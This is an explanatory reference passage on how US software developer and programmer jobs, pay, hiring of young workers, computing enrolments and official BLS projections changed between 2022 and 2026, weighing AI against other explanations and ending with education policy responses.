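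## 2022 to 2026: what happened to programmers' jobs, pay and enrolments

Official counts of programmers' jobs in the United States stop at May 2025, before AI could do the week-long programming tasks it can do now. Job adverts, payroll records and unemployment claims give more recent evidence. Researchers disagree about how much of the change AI caused.

### Jobs and pay to 2025

The official counts come from BLS's survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed. The table combines the survey's 2024 and 2025 results for developers and programmers.

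| Occupation | Jobs, May 2024 | Jobs, May 2025 | Median pay, May 2024 | Median pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,654,440 | 1,687,890 | $133,080 | $135,980 |
| Computer programmers | 109,870 | 92,230 | $98,670 | $100,390 |

The number of developer jobs rose by 33,450 and the number of programmer jobs fell by 17,640, so the two occupations together were still growing. But developer jobs rose by only 2 percent in the year, down from an average of more than 4 percent a year between 2014 and 2024.

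The number of programmer jobs has been falling for more than two decades. BLS counted 457,320 programmers in 2002 and 247,690 in 2017, a decline of about 4 percent a year. The number then fell by 11 percent a year from 2017 to 2024, and by 16 percent in the year to May 2025. AI may have contributed to the most recent losses, but not to the long decline before them.

Pay for developers and programmers is still rising, but no longer faster than other workers' pay. In the year to May 2025, median pay rose by 2.2 percent for developers and 1.7 percent for programmers, compared with 3.0 percent for all workers. Developers' average pay rose by 11 percent from May 2022 to May 2025, while the average for all occupations rose by 13 percent. The median developer still earned more than two and a half times as much as the median worker.

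These figures would be slow to show a sudden change. The technical note to BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) explains that the May 2025 estimates combine six survey rounds, the earliest from November 2022. BLS updates each workplace's total employment but works out the mix of occupations from all six rounds, three of which date from before 2024.

### Job adverts and graduate unemployment

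Job adverts respond faster. In the United States, adverts for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. By mid-2026 they were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level, although job adverts overall had returned to theirs, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm.

Adverts for developers seem to have passed their low point. They rose by almost 15 percent between February 2025 and mid-2026, while adverts for all jobs fell by 7 percent. Indeed's researchers note that the rise began when Anthropic released Claude Code, but they do not treat the timing as proof that AI agents caused it. Adverts are an imperfect guide to hiring, partly because AI makes them so easy to write that employers may post more of them without intending to fill the jobs.

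New graduates have had a harder time than these totals suggest. The Associated Press' *Computer science grads focus on AI skills in choppy job market* (September 2026) put unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1 percent, and reported higher employment rates for graduates in philosophy, art history and ethnic studies. The comparison shows that a computing degree no longer gave beginners the near-certainty of work that had attracted many of them. It does not show that the other subjects led to better jobs, because a graduate working in a café counts as employed.

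### The Stanford payroll study

The most detailed evidence about young workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms with more than 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the 2023 scores from Eloundou and colleagues. It then used ADP's records to track how many people of each age worked in each group every month.

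Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 6 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service. Employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6 to 9 percent.

The researchers compared workers within the same firm, because young people in exposed jobs might have worked for firms that ran into trouble. If a bank cuts its young programmers by 20 percent and its young security guards by 5 percent, the number of programmers falls by 16 percent relative to the number of guards (0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.84). Trouble at the bank could explain why both groups shrank, but not why the bank cut programmers more than guards.

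With this control for firm-level shocks, the relative fall across the whole sample was also 16 percent. Estimates for older workers were much smaller and could have been due to chance. The paper also gives the fall as 15 log points, which is strictly a fall of about 14 percent. The 16 percent figure is how far the least exposed young workers had pulled ahead.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) published a revision in August 2026 with data to June 2026 and a simpler headline measure. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

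The revision makes the original estimate of a 16 percent fall less certain. With better matching of job titles to occupations, the estimates that control for firm-level shocks became sensitive to the choice of sample. They still pointed to a fall, but some were imprecise.

Other results in the revision show that the 19 percent gap opened because firms hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed young people in exposed jobs more often. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. There was no general loss of exposed jobs, since total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. Base pay changed little, though the data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter a great deal in software.

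In October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures every month, reported a large fall in the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 and modest falls in the next-youngest groups. The number of older developers grew.

The best evidence that AI contributed comes from comparing occupations by how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, by about 10 percent for each standard deviation of that kind of use. The effect was smaller for older workers. Collaborative use had no clear effect on young workers and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern, but the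 occupations where people delegate most to AI may also differ in other ways.

Another limitation is that ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample. It was only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, and could have been due to chance. The two sources are much closer in professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23 and 21 points. These industries employ many software developers, so the finding is more reliable for developers than for young workers in general.

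### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

If generative AI caused these losses, they should have begun after companies could use it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tests the timing with monthly records of unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025. It estimates the chance that a worker was claiming benefits for 22 broad groups of occupations in each state.

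Workers in occupations exposed to AI are normally much less likely to claim unemployment benefits than workers in construction, for example. This gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release in November, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. Claims in the exposed occupations levelled off after the release instead of rising faster.

GitHub's Copilot became generally available in June 2022, but it could hardly have affected office administrators or lawyers, whose unemployment claims rose at about the same time.

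Frank and colleagues also studied more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start in jobs highly exposed to AI, and this was true before ChatGPT appeared. These graduates were also under-represented across well-paid jobs, which suggests that the job market was weak for graduates as a whole.

This is strong evidence that ChatGPT did not start the decline, but weaker evidence that AI has had no effect since. Unemployment claims mostly record people who have lost jobs, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the damage came through reduced hiring. A graduate who has never had a job usually cannot claim. The LinkedIn data on new jobs also end in December 2024, before capable programming agents arrived.

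In 2025 the Stanford researchers wrote that AI exposure did not meaningfully predict young workers' employment before language models spread. Replying to the argument about timing in their revised paper, they accept that employment in the most and least exposed occupations was already diverging. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because people could do those jobs from home. This relative employment then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

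A market correcting itself after a boom should have settled once it returned to normal, but this one kept falling for more than three years. This is a good argument against the idea that the whole decline was a correction. It does not show what pushed employment below its old level, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and do not establish that AI was the cause.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. A February 2026 update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that, with the fullest set of controls, the falls in exposed occupations become statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably caused the earlier falls. This fits what AI could do at the time, since the best models of 2023 could complete only programming tasks that take a person a few minutes, which is too little to replace a junior developer.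 The evidence best fits other forces starting the decline in 2022 and AI adding to it from about 2024.

### Testing the other explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by adding controls to their estimates. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed between November 2022 and June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth.

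| Characteristics of occupations held constant | Relative change (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Share of adverts offering remote work | −15.2 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote work and degrees together | −8.0 |

The last figure could be due to chance. Most of the reduction comes from degrees.

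The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to hire in anticipation of profits. Frank and colleagues found that the shrinking advantage of exposed workers closely followed the Fed's rate. Once they accounted for the rate, the period after ChatGPT's release added almost nothing to the explanation.

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the results in the Stanford table, but that test is weak. Its sensitivity measure uses rate changes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, with construction among the most sensitive occupations, so it may miss how high rates affect software companies. The timing is better evidence, because the gap for young workers kept growing after rates stopped rising and later fell. Interest rates are therefore a good explanation for 2022 and 2023 but a poor one for 2026.

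**Over-hiring.** Technology firms expanded rapidly during the pandemic and then cut back. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, told CIO Dive that AI had not caused the slump in technology hiring but might be slowing the recovery. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the same gap after they removed all computing occupations from their sample, and a slightly smaller one without technology firms. Over-hiring in technology therefore cannot explain why young people lost ground in other exposed occupations. The test without computing occupations excludes programmers, for whom over-hiring remains a convincing explanation of the first two years.

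**Tax rules.** From 2022, American firms had to deduct the cost of research, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. A firm that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers in the United States made no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 of their salaries in the first year. It therefore owed 21 percent federal tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000. Because firms could deduct the rest later, the rule did the most harm to young companies short of cash.

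Frank and colleagues list the rule as a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs. It took effect at the right time to have contributed to the slump. But Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, and employment of young workers in exposed jobs continued to fall behind over the following year. The rule also gave firms no reason to cut beginners rather than experienced developers, whose salaries are larger.

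Remote work makes offshoring easier, and beginners may learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. The economists Lambert and Schindler concluded that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could and still found an effect of AI exposure. The disagreement may come from the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and workers' ages, while Lambert and Schindler used online profiles, job adverts and a measure of seniority.

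Young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs done mostly on site, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk. Offshoring is unlikely to be the main cause there, but it could still matter for software, which is easy to write anywhere. None of these studies counts the developer jobs that American firms have moved abroad since 2022.

By 2022 colleges were producing more than twice as many computing graduates as they had around 2010, and the Associated Press attributes part of the 7.1 percent unemployment rate to this growth. More graduates competing for the same number of jobs would raise unemployment, but it should not reduce the number who have jobs. If anything, it should make beginners cheaper to hire and encourage firms to take on more of them. Since employment of young developers fell, employers must also have wanted fewer of them.

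Controlling for the share of workers with degrees halves the estimated gap, and no other control in the table makes a large difference. One possible reason is that something other than AI, such as the pandemic's disruption of their education, damaged the job market for all young graduates. Another is that AI may be best at the kind of formal knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, from 9 to 18 points. Among occupations where few workers have degrees, young people's employment also fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, which is evidence that the education of recent graduates is not the whole explanation.

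### A recovery for experienced developers

When employers began recruiting developers again, they mostly wanted experienced people. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the rise in software job adverts between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 percent, with some jobs counted in both groups. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 47 percent of software job adverts in April 2026 mentioned AI.

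According to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), 4.5 percent of software job adverts in early 2026 were for entry-level jobs and 69.3 percent were for senior ones. But entry-level adverts were already rare in technology before generative AI. Their share fell by little more than one percentage point between 2019 and 2025, while the share of mid-level adverts fell by 7.7 points. Frank and colleagues also cite research from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that adverts for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations had declined at similar rates.

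These findings seem to conflict with the payroll records partly because the two sources group people differently. Indeed's mid-level category covers jobs that ask for two to four years of experience. Many developers aged 24 or 25 would apply for those jobs, but the Stanford study counts them among its youngest workers. Firms also recruit many graduates through internships and university visits, and these hires do not appear in the advert data.

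### Why fewer junior hires is a different problem from fewer jobs

Total employment in an occupation can look healthy for years if firms only stop hiring beginners, whereas it falls quickly when experienced workers have to leave.

Suppose an occupation has 1,000 developers with 40-year careers, so 25 start and 25 retire each year. Firms then halve their hiring of beginners for five years. The total falls to about 940, a loss of 6 percent that growth elsewhere could easily hide. But the number of developers with less than five years' experience falls from 125 to about 62. Ten years later, when this group should be leading projects, it is still half its usual size.

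Official counts could miss a large fall in employment among young workers because they are a small share of the total. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4 percent of the Stanford sample in November 2022. The growth in developer jobs and pay is good evidence that AI has not replaced developers, but it is weak evidence about the prospects of someone trying to become one.

Indeed's researchers note that young people who enter the labour market when hiring is weak can earn less for up to a decade, even after the economy recovers. Employers also face a problem later. Ullrich asked in Fortune (2026) where firms would find senior staff if they were not training junior ones.

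Firms already had little reason to train people, because rivals could then hire them. Junior developers used to offset part of the cost of their training by doing simple work, such as fixing small bugs. If AI does that work more cheaply, firms must wait longer before a beginner's work is worth what they cost.

Evidence on the kinds of knowledge that jobs require fits this account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and formal courses, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend on practice and mentoring. Both findings are simple correlations, and only the one for practical knowledge remains after controlling for the share of workers with degrees.

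### Students leave computing

Students have responded quickly. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at American colleges was more than 12 percent lower in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported by Business Standard in October. Undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly. Over two years, enrolment fell 18 percent in undergraduate computing programmes and 27 percent in graduate ones.

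Press coverage linked the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. Frank and colleagues worry that students are reacting to a mistaken story. They used course descriptions from American colleges to estimate how much of each graduate's degree covered tasks that language models can help with, such as writing and coding. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose degrees covered more of these tasks found work slightly sooner, and those who entered jobs exposed to AI earned slightly more.

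This finding is a reason not to drop such subjects from a degree, but the effects are small and students choose their own courses. It also provides little guidance about a degree that starts in 2026, because the descriptions date from 2017 or earlier and the job data end in 2024.

### The enrolment cycle

The number of computing students has fallen before. US colleges awarded about 42,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 1986 and about 24,000 a year in the mid-1990s, according to the US Department of Education. The number then rose to nearly 60,000 in 2004 and fell to about 38,000 in 2009. Each time, enrolment followed the job market with a delay, because students choose a subject about four years before they look for work in it.

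The delay between choosing a degree and finishing it can produce a cycle by itself. Suppose employers want 100,000 computing graduates every year. One year only 80,000 graduate, so job offers are unusually good and 120,000 new students choose the subject. Four years later there are 20,000 too many graduates, and some struggle to find work. This puts off new students, so only 80,000 enrol, and four years later there is another shortage. Economists call this a *cobweb*, after the shape it makes on a graph of supply and demand. In the 1970s the economist Richard Freeman used the model to explain swings in the number of American engineering graduates.

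The dot-com boom and its aftermath fit the pattern well. Technology companies collapsed in 2000 and 2001, but the number of graduates peaked in 2004, because those students had enrolled at the height of the boom. The smallest classes graduated around 2009. Over the next decade, employers created more computing jobs than BLS had projected, and people who had ignored the gloomy advice of the mid-2000s about computing careers did well.

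Most students who graduated in computing between 2023 and 2026 chose the subject between 2019 and 2022, when technology firms were hiring fast. Students who decided against it in autumn 2026 would have graduated in about 2030. If the slump of the past four years is mostly cyclical, students who enrol now will face less competition and may do well.

However, in earlier slumps computers could not write programs. If AI keeps taking over the work that firms used to give beginners, a smaller student intake is a sensible adjustment and need not lead to a shortage. Graduates in 2030 may also have to compete with people from earlier, larger classes who never got a first job in software.

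## 2024 to 2026: official and expert forecasts revised for AI

In August 2026, BLS projected that the number of software developers would grow by 10 percent between 2025 and 2035. Students who started a degree in autumn 2024 would have seen projected growth of 18 percent.

### Three projections in two years

BLS publishes new ten-year projections every year, and the table compares the last three for developers and programmers. Some programmer figures are missing from BLS's own pages, so the programmer job counts for 2023–33 come from O*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends* and the latest programmer percentage comes from WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook* (2026). Both sites republish BLS data.

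| Projection | Developers, first year | Developers, last year | Change | Programmers, first year | Programmers, last year | Change | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | 1,692,100 | 1,995,700 | +17.9% | 139,400 | 126,000 | −9.6% | +4.0% |
| 2024–34 | 1,693,800 | 1,961,400 | +15.8% | 121,200 | 113,900 | −6% | +3.1% |
| 2025–35 | 1,717,800 | 1,892,600 | +10.2% | | | −7.3% | +3.5% |

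BLS now expects about 103,000 fewer developers in 2035 than it had expected for 2033. It slightly raised its projection for all occupations combined in the latest round, so a gloomier view of the whole economy doesn't explain the drop. Its projections for some other jobs that AI might affect changed little. The projected decline in office and administrative jobs went from 3.9 to 4.0 percent, and projected growth for data scientists rose from 33.5 to 34.6 percent.

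Developer jobs had already fallen behind the pace implied by the earlier projection. If growth were steady, the 2023–33 figures implied about 61,000 new jobs in the first two years, but BLS counted about 26,000. BLS projects only the final year, so a slow start doesn't prove the projection wrong, but jobs would have to grow much faster to reach it.

BLS projected that programmers would lose 13,400 jobs between 2023 and 2033, but they lost 18,200 in the first year. It then projected a loss of 7,200 for 2024–34, and its employer survey recorded more than twice that loss in the year to May 2025.

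BLS has not said exactly why it cut the figure for developers. Its occupational profile gives only reasons for growth: AI, robots and connected devices all need software, and firms are spending more on computer security. In a factsheet on AI, BLS says most of its AI-related changes were in computing, the arts and media, business administration and law. Some reflected new technology, while others adjusted or removed factors carried over from earlier projections. So BLS may have concluded that AI would reduce the need for developers, or that an older source of growth was fading. It planned to publish a detailed article on the projections later in 2026.

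### How BLS allows for AI

A poster by BLS staff, *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, describes how they account for AI in their projections. They first chose which occupations to study using published exposure scores, initially from Felten and colleagues and later also from Eloundou and colleagues. For each occupation, they asked whether AI would let fewer people do the same work, replace people outright, or create new demand for them. They then made conservative changes to the staffing patterns.

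BLS keeps the historical trend where the evidence is not convincing. Its model could allow for AI raising productivity faster in some industries than in others, but BLS has no data on how large those differences would be and considers guessing them "highly speculative".

Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, defend this caution with two precedents. In the early 2000s digital cameras were already replacing film, so BLS projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014, although the data did not yet show a decline. In the 2010s many people expected self-driving trucks, but BLS judged that regulation and safety concerns would delay them and made no adjustment. The number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

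BLS was right about the truck drivers but less accurate in the photography case, where the number of workers fell 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800. BLS predicted only about a third of that decline, even though the evidence was convincing and the direction was clear.

BLS also publishes its reason for each change to a staffing pattern. In the 2024–34 round it raised developers' share of jobs across all industries because more devices contain software, and raised it further in research firms because of work on AI, robots and vehicles. Neither reason involves AI reducing the number of developers a firm needs, although BLS did expect AI to slightly offset growth in information security analysts. It lowered programmers' share across all industries because of automation, and lowered it further in computer services firms because other computing staff were taking over the work.

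The forecast for database administrators, who maintain an organisation's stored data, shows how quickly such judgements can change. Machovec and colleagues acknowledged that AI could do many of their tasks, but argued that demand for data systems would outweigh the gain in productivity, which is essentially the argument BLS makes for developers. BLS accordingly projected growth of 8.2 percent for administrators for 2023–33. In the next round it lowered their share of jobs because software and other staff were absorbing their tasks, and for 2025–35 it projects a decline of 0.1 percent, according to WageDex.

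### Why BLS still expects more developers

Machovec and colleagues accept that AI is well suited to developers' work. But if each developer produces more, software becomes cheaper, and customers may buy more of it. Firms also need developers to build and maintain AI systems. Machovec and colleagues found no clear evidence that the productivity gain would outweigh this extra demand, so BLS projected continued growth in developer employment.

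Whether that is right depends on how strongly demand responds, because developers gain jobs only if demand grows faster than productivity. If AI raises the output of each of a company's 100 developers by 50 percent, the company needs only 67 of them to produce the same amount of software. It needs all 100 if lower prices lead customers to buy 50 percent more, and 133 if they buy twice as much.

The same arithmetic applies to BLS's latest projection, that the number of developers will grow by 10 percent by 2035. If output per developer rises by 50 percent over that period, the country has to produce 65 percent more software for the projection to hold. If output per developer doubles, the country has to produce 120 percent more.

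BLS made a similar argument about programmers in 1984, but most of the extra demand went to systems analysts. That history supports the argument for computing as a whole but not for any one job title. In the poster, BLS staff likewise expect occupations that focus on design to do better than those that focus on producing code, and they think security flaws in AI-written code will create work for testers.

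Downloads have not kept up with the number of new apps, so there is little sign so far that customers want much more software. But apps are only a small part of the market, because most firms commission software for their own use.

### The AI exposure categories

With the 2025–35 projections, BLS published the four exposure levels mentioned at the start of this reference. It put 206 of its 831 occupations in the highest level, according to TechInformed, a technology news site.

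BLS based the levels on three sets of theoretical scores, by Felten and colleagues, Eloundou and colleagues, and Eisfeldt and colleagues, and on two records of the tasks people had used Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for. It ranked the occupations within each source from 0 to 1, then calculated one median rank for theory and one for use. An occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 and usage ranks of 0.80 and 0.60 would get medians of 0.90 and 0.70. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar occupations into low, moderate, high and very high levels.

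The five sources are not fully independent. Eisfeldt and colleagues asked a language model to apply Eloundou and colleagues' method, and Anthropic counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it as one AI could speed up. An error in those ratings would therefore affect two of the five sources, and a flaw in the method would affect three. The theoretical scores also describe AI from mid-2023 or earlier. All five sources treat a job as a list of separate tasks, so they miss cases where one task that AI can't do delays the rest.

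BLS's projections support its warning that a level does not forecast employment. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the highest level, but BLS projects that by 2035 the number of customer service representatives will fall by 5 percent (141,800 jobs) and the number of web developers will grow by nearly 4 percent. Older technology is also a major cause of some of the steepest projected declines. BLS expects the number of data-entry keyers to fall by 26 percent, partly because scanners and mobile devices now capture the data.

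### The first year of results

In May 2026 new employment counts allowed a first check on the jobs BLS had expected AI to affect. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) followed 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed, which together had about 10 million jobs. Employment in these occupations fell 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew 0.8 percent. They lost roughly 20,000 jobs and ended the year with about 100,000 fewer than if they had grown as fast as total employment. The largest losses were among customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople. Rapid growth in the number of medical secretaries offset some of the losses.

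The gap is wider than BLS had projected. In the overview of its 2024–34 projections, BLS listed 24 occupations, with 11.9 million jobs, as examples of where it expected AI to have an effect. Its projections imply that their combined employment will fall 0.8 percent over the decade, while total employment grows 3.1 percent. These occupations would fall behind by about 0.4 percentage points a year, whereas Bloomberg's 18 fell behind by a full point. The comparison is rough because the two lists are probably similar but not identical.

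However, a one-point gap in a year is not evidence of an AI shock, because the flagged occupations include many office jobs, and their decline could be an older trend continuing. Office and administrative jobs' share of employment fell by about 2 percentage points between 2014 and 2024. They lagged total employment by about 1.7 percent a year, mostly before generative AI existed. The first year therefore suggests that BLS was wrong to expect the decline of such jobs to slow, but one year of data isn't enough to tell whether AI made the decline faster.

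The survey's estimates also respond slowly to change, because each combines six rounds of data and those for May 2024 and May 2025 share four. If firms had suddenly begun replacing clerks with AI in early 2025, much of the effect would appear only in later estimates. The May 2025 figures also predate AI agents that can work for hours on their own.

### Forecasts of much faster change

Some AI company leaders expect a far larger effect on jobs than BLS does. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years.

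The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Its forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. If AI helps build better AI, progress could accelerate in a way it has not with any earlier technology.

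Economists are more cautious. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with a proven record of accuracy and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It asked them how likely three scenarios for AI in 2030 were, and what would happen to the economy in each. The table gives the software part of each scenario and the economists' average probability. The last column gives the share of adults the economists expect to be working or looking for work in 2050, as reported in HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. That share was 62.6 percent in 2025.

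| Scenario | What AI can do in software by 2030 | Probability | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | 39% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | 47% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | Better than all freelance software engineers | 14% | 55.0% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expect unemployment of only about 6 percent. They attribute about half of the fall in labour force participation by 2050, or around 10 million jobs, to AI, and most of the rest to an ageing population. But they are very unsure, and their range for participation in 2050 in that scenario is 45.5 to 61 percent.

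Many economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they came into wide use. They expected AI's gains to be uneven, because some industries still depend on human labour, and expected shortages of power, chips and data centres to slow AI's spread. BLS relies on the same historical argument. That argument may be weakest for software, since firms can give developers a new AI tool without buying machinery or changing a factory. On the prediction site Metaculus, some forecasters responding to *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers* gave this shorter delay as a reason to expect fewer developer jobs, while others expected cheaper software to lead to more projects.

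AI has already progressed faster in software than the economists' slow scenario projected. By November 2026 the best models succeeded at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person a working week. That is well beyond the slow scenario's half of day-long jobs, but short of almost all five-day jobs. The comparison is inexact because METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs, and the scenarios also cover robots and require AI to be as cheap and reliable as people. The economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance of describing 2030, but its software part looked out of date within a year of the survey.

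Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. The experts' forecast of labor force participation in 2050 is only about 4 percentage points lower in the rapid AI progress scenario than in the slow one. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore not settle the disagreement about jobs.

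The AI Futures Project forecasts what AI will be able to do, while BLS projects employment on the assumption that technology will advance at its historical pace. If the AI Futures Project is right, that assumption is wrong, and BLS has said that its method can't handle such a case.

### How wrong the developer projection could be

BLS greatly overestimated the growth in developer jobs in 2000–10 and greatly underestimated it in 2012–22 and 2014–24. The table shows how errors of the same size would change the projection of 1,892,600 developers in 2035.

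| If BLS is as wrong as it was in | Developers compared with the projection | Developers in 2035 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–10 | about a third fewer | about 1.25 million | −27% |
| 2012–22 | at least 23% more | at least 2.3 million | at least +35% |
| 2014–24 | about 28% more | about 2.4 million | +41% |

In the 1984–95 evaluation, the average error for occupations with more than 500,000 workers was 12 percent. With an error of that size, a forecast of 10 percent growth in the number of developers could mean anything from a 2 percent fall to a 25 percent rise, so a student can't safely conclude from it that the occupation will grow.

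BLS's two most recent misses were underestimates, so the record of the past decade suggests that its current figure is more likely to be too low. Evidence from the past two years points the other way, because the 2023–33 projection is so far running too high and BLS has lowered its figure twice since. BLS's earlier overestimate came from a projection that started at the top of a technology boom, and developer adverts peaked in 2022, just before the 2023–33 projection began.

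BLS was too optimistic about programmers in all three rounds of projections, and the decline in their employment in 2014–24 was more than seven times as large as projected. BLS now projects a 7.3 percent decline. An actual decline several times larger would be an ordinary error by that standard, although some of the lost jobs would probably reappear under the title of developer.

These errors are a fair guide only if technology keeps changing software work as it did between 1984 and 2024. In those decades, each new tool took over part of the work and left people to do the rest, so growing demand for software still created jobs. In the earlier example of a team that spends 30 of every 100 hours on coding, AI that did all the coding still left 70 hours of other work. If AI also cut those 70 hours to ten, each developer could produce ten times as much, and software output would have to reach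 eleven times its present level for BLS's projection to come true. None of BLS's past errors about developers came from a change like that.

The closer precedents are occupations whose central task was taken over by machines. Between 1996 and 2006, the number of typists fell by nearly five times as much as BLS had projected. The cases of typists and photographic process workers suggest that BLS may get the direction of such changes right but greatly underestimate their speed. These cases are extreme, though, and the number of bank tellers kept growing for years after cash machines took over part of their work.

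The size of BLS's past errors also doesn't indicate how likely such a break is. The economists in the survey gave a 14 percent chance that AI will surpass all freelance software engineers, along with most other workers, by 2030. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 percent or higher chance of something at least as dramatic by 2028.

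## 2025 to 2026: how education policy is responding and what the evidence supports

Governments put programming into schools partly because forecasters expected a shortage of programmers. Since 2025, several have added lessons about AI, partly because they expect employers to want people who can work with it.

### AI lessons in schools

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (Federal Register, 2025), to promote AI literacy and "develop an AI-ready workforce". The order directs a White House task force to run a national AI competition for pupils and teachers and to work with companies and universities on online teaching materials. The Education Secretary must favour AI when awarding teacher-training grants, including for training in basic computer science, and the Labor Secretary must set goals for apprenticeships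 in AI-related occupations.

The order does not require any school to teach AI, and it relies on existing programmes and whatever money Congress provides. It calls for targets for how many young people take part in courses, not for what they learn. Code.org's count of Hour of Code participants had the same weakness.

China has been more prescriptive. Schools in Beijing have had to give every pupil at least eight hours of AI lessons a year since September 2025. Under national guidelines from May 2025, primary pupils are introduced to AI but may not use open-ended generative tools on their own, while older pupils learn how AI works and build projects with it. Estonia's AI Leap programme, which also began in September 2025, aimed to give about 20,000 pupils aged 16 and 17 free access to AI tools and to train 3,000 teachers to use them across all subjects. The pupils in these programmes are still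 at school, so nobody can know yet how the lessons will affect their work or pay.

Code.org replaced its Hour of Code with an Hour of AI in 2025. That May it also helped organise an open letter in which more than 250 chief executives called for computer science and AI to become a core part of schooling. They wrote that one high school computing course raises wages by 8 percent for all students. This misreads the Maryland study, in which 8 percent was the average wage gain across a group of students, most of whom never took a course.

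Colleges are changing their computing degrees too. In 2025 Magdalena Balazinska, who heads the University of Washington's computer science school, told the news site GeekWire that AI could now turn a precise design into code, and that the school's job was to train software engineers, not coders. The Associated Press reports that colleges are testing internships tailored to particular businesses and teaching students more about using AI tools. More of their graduates now go to smaller firms that want help deciding how to use AI. One Tulane graduate sent out hundreds of applications without success before a civil engineering firm hired him because he had worked on an AI search tool in a group project.

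### England rewrites its computing curriculum

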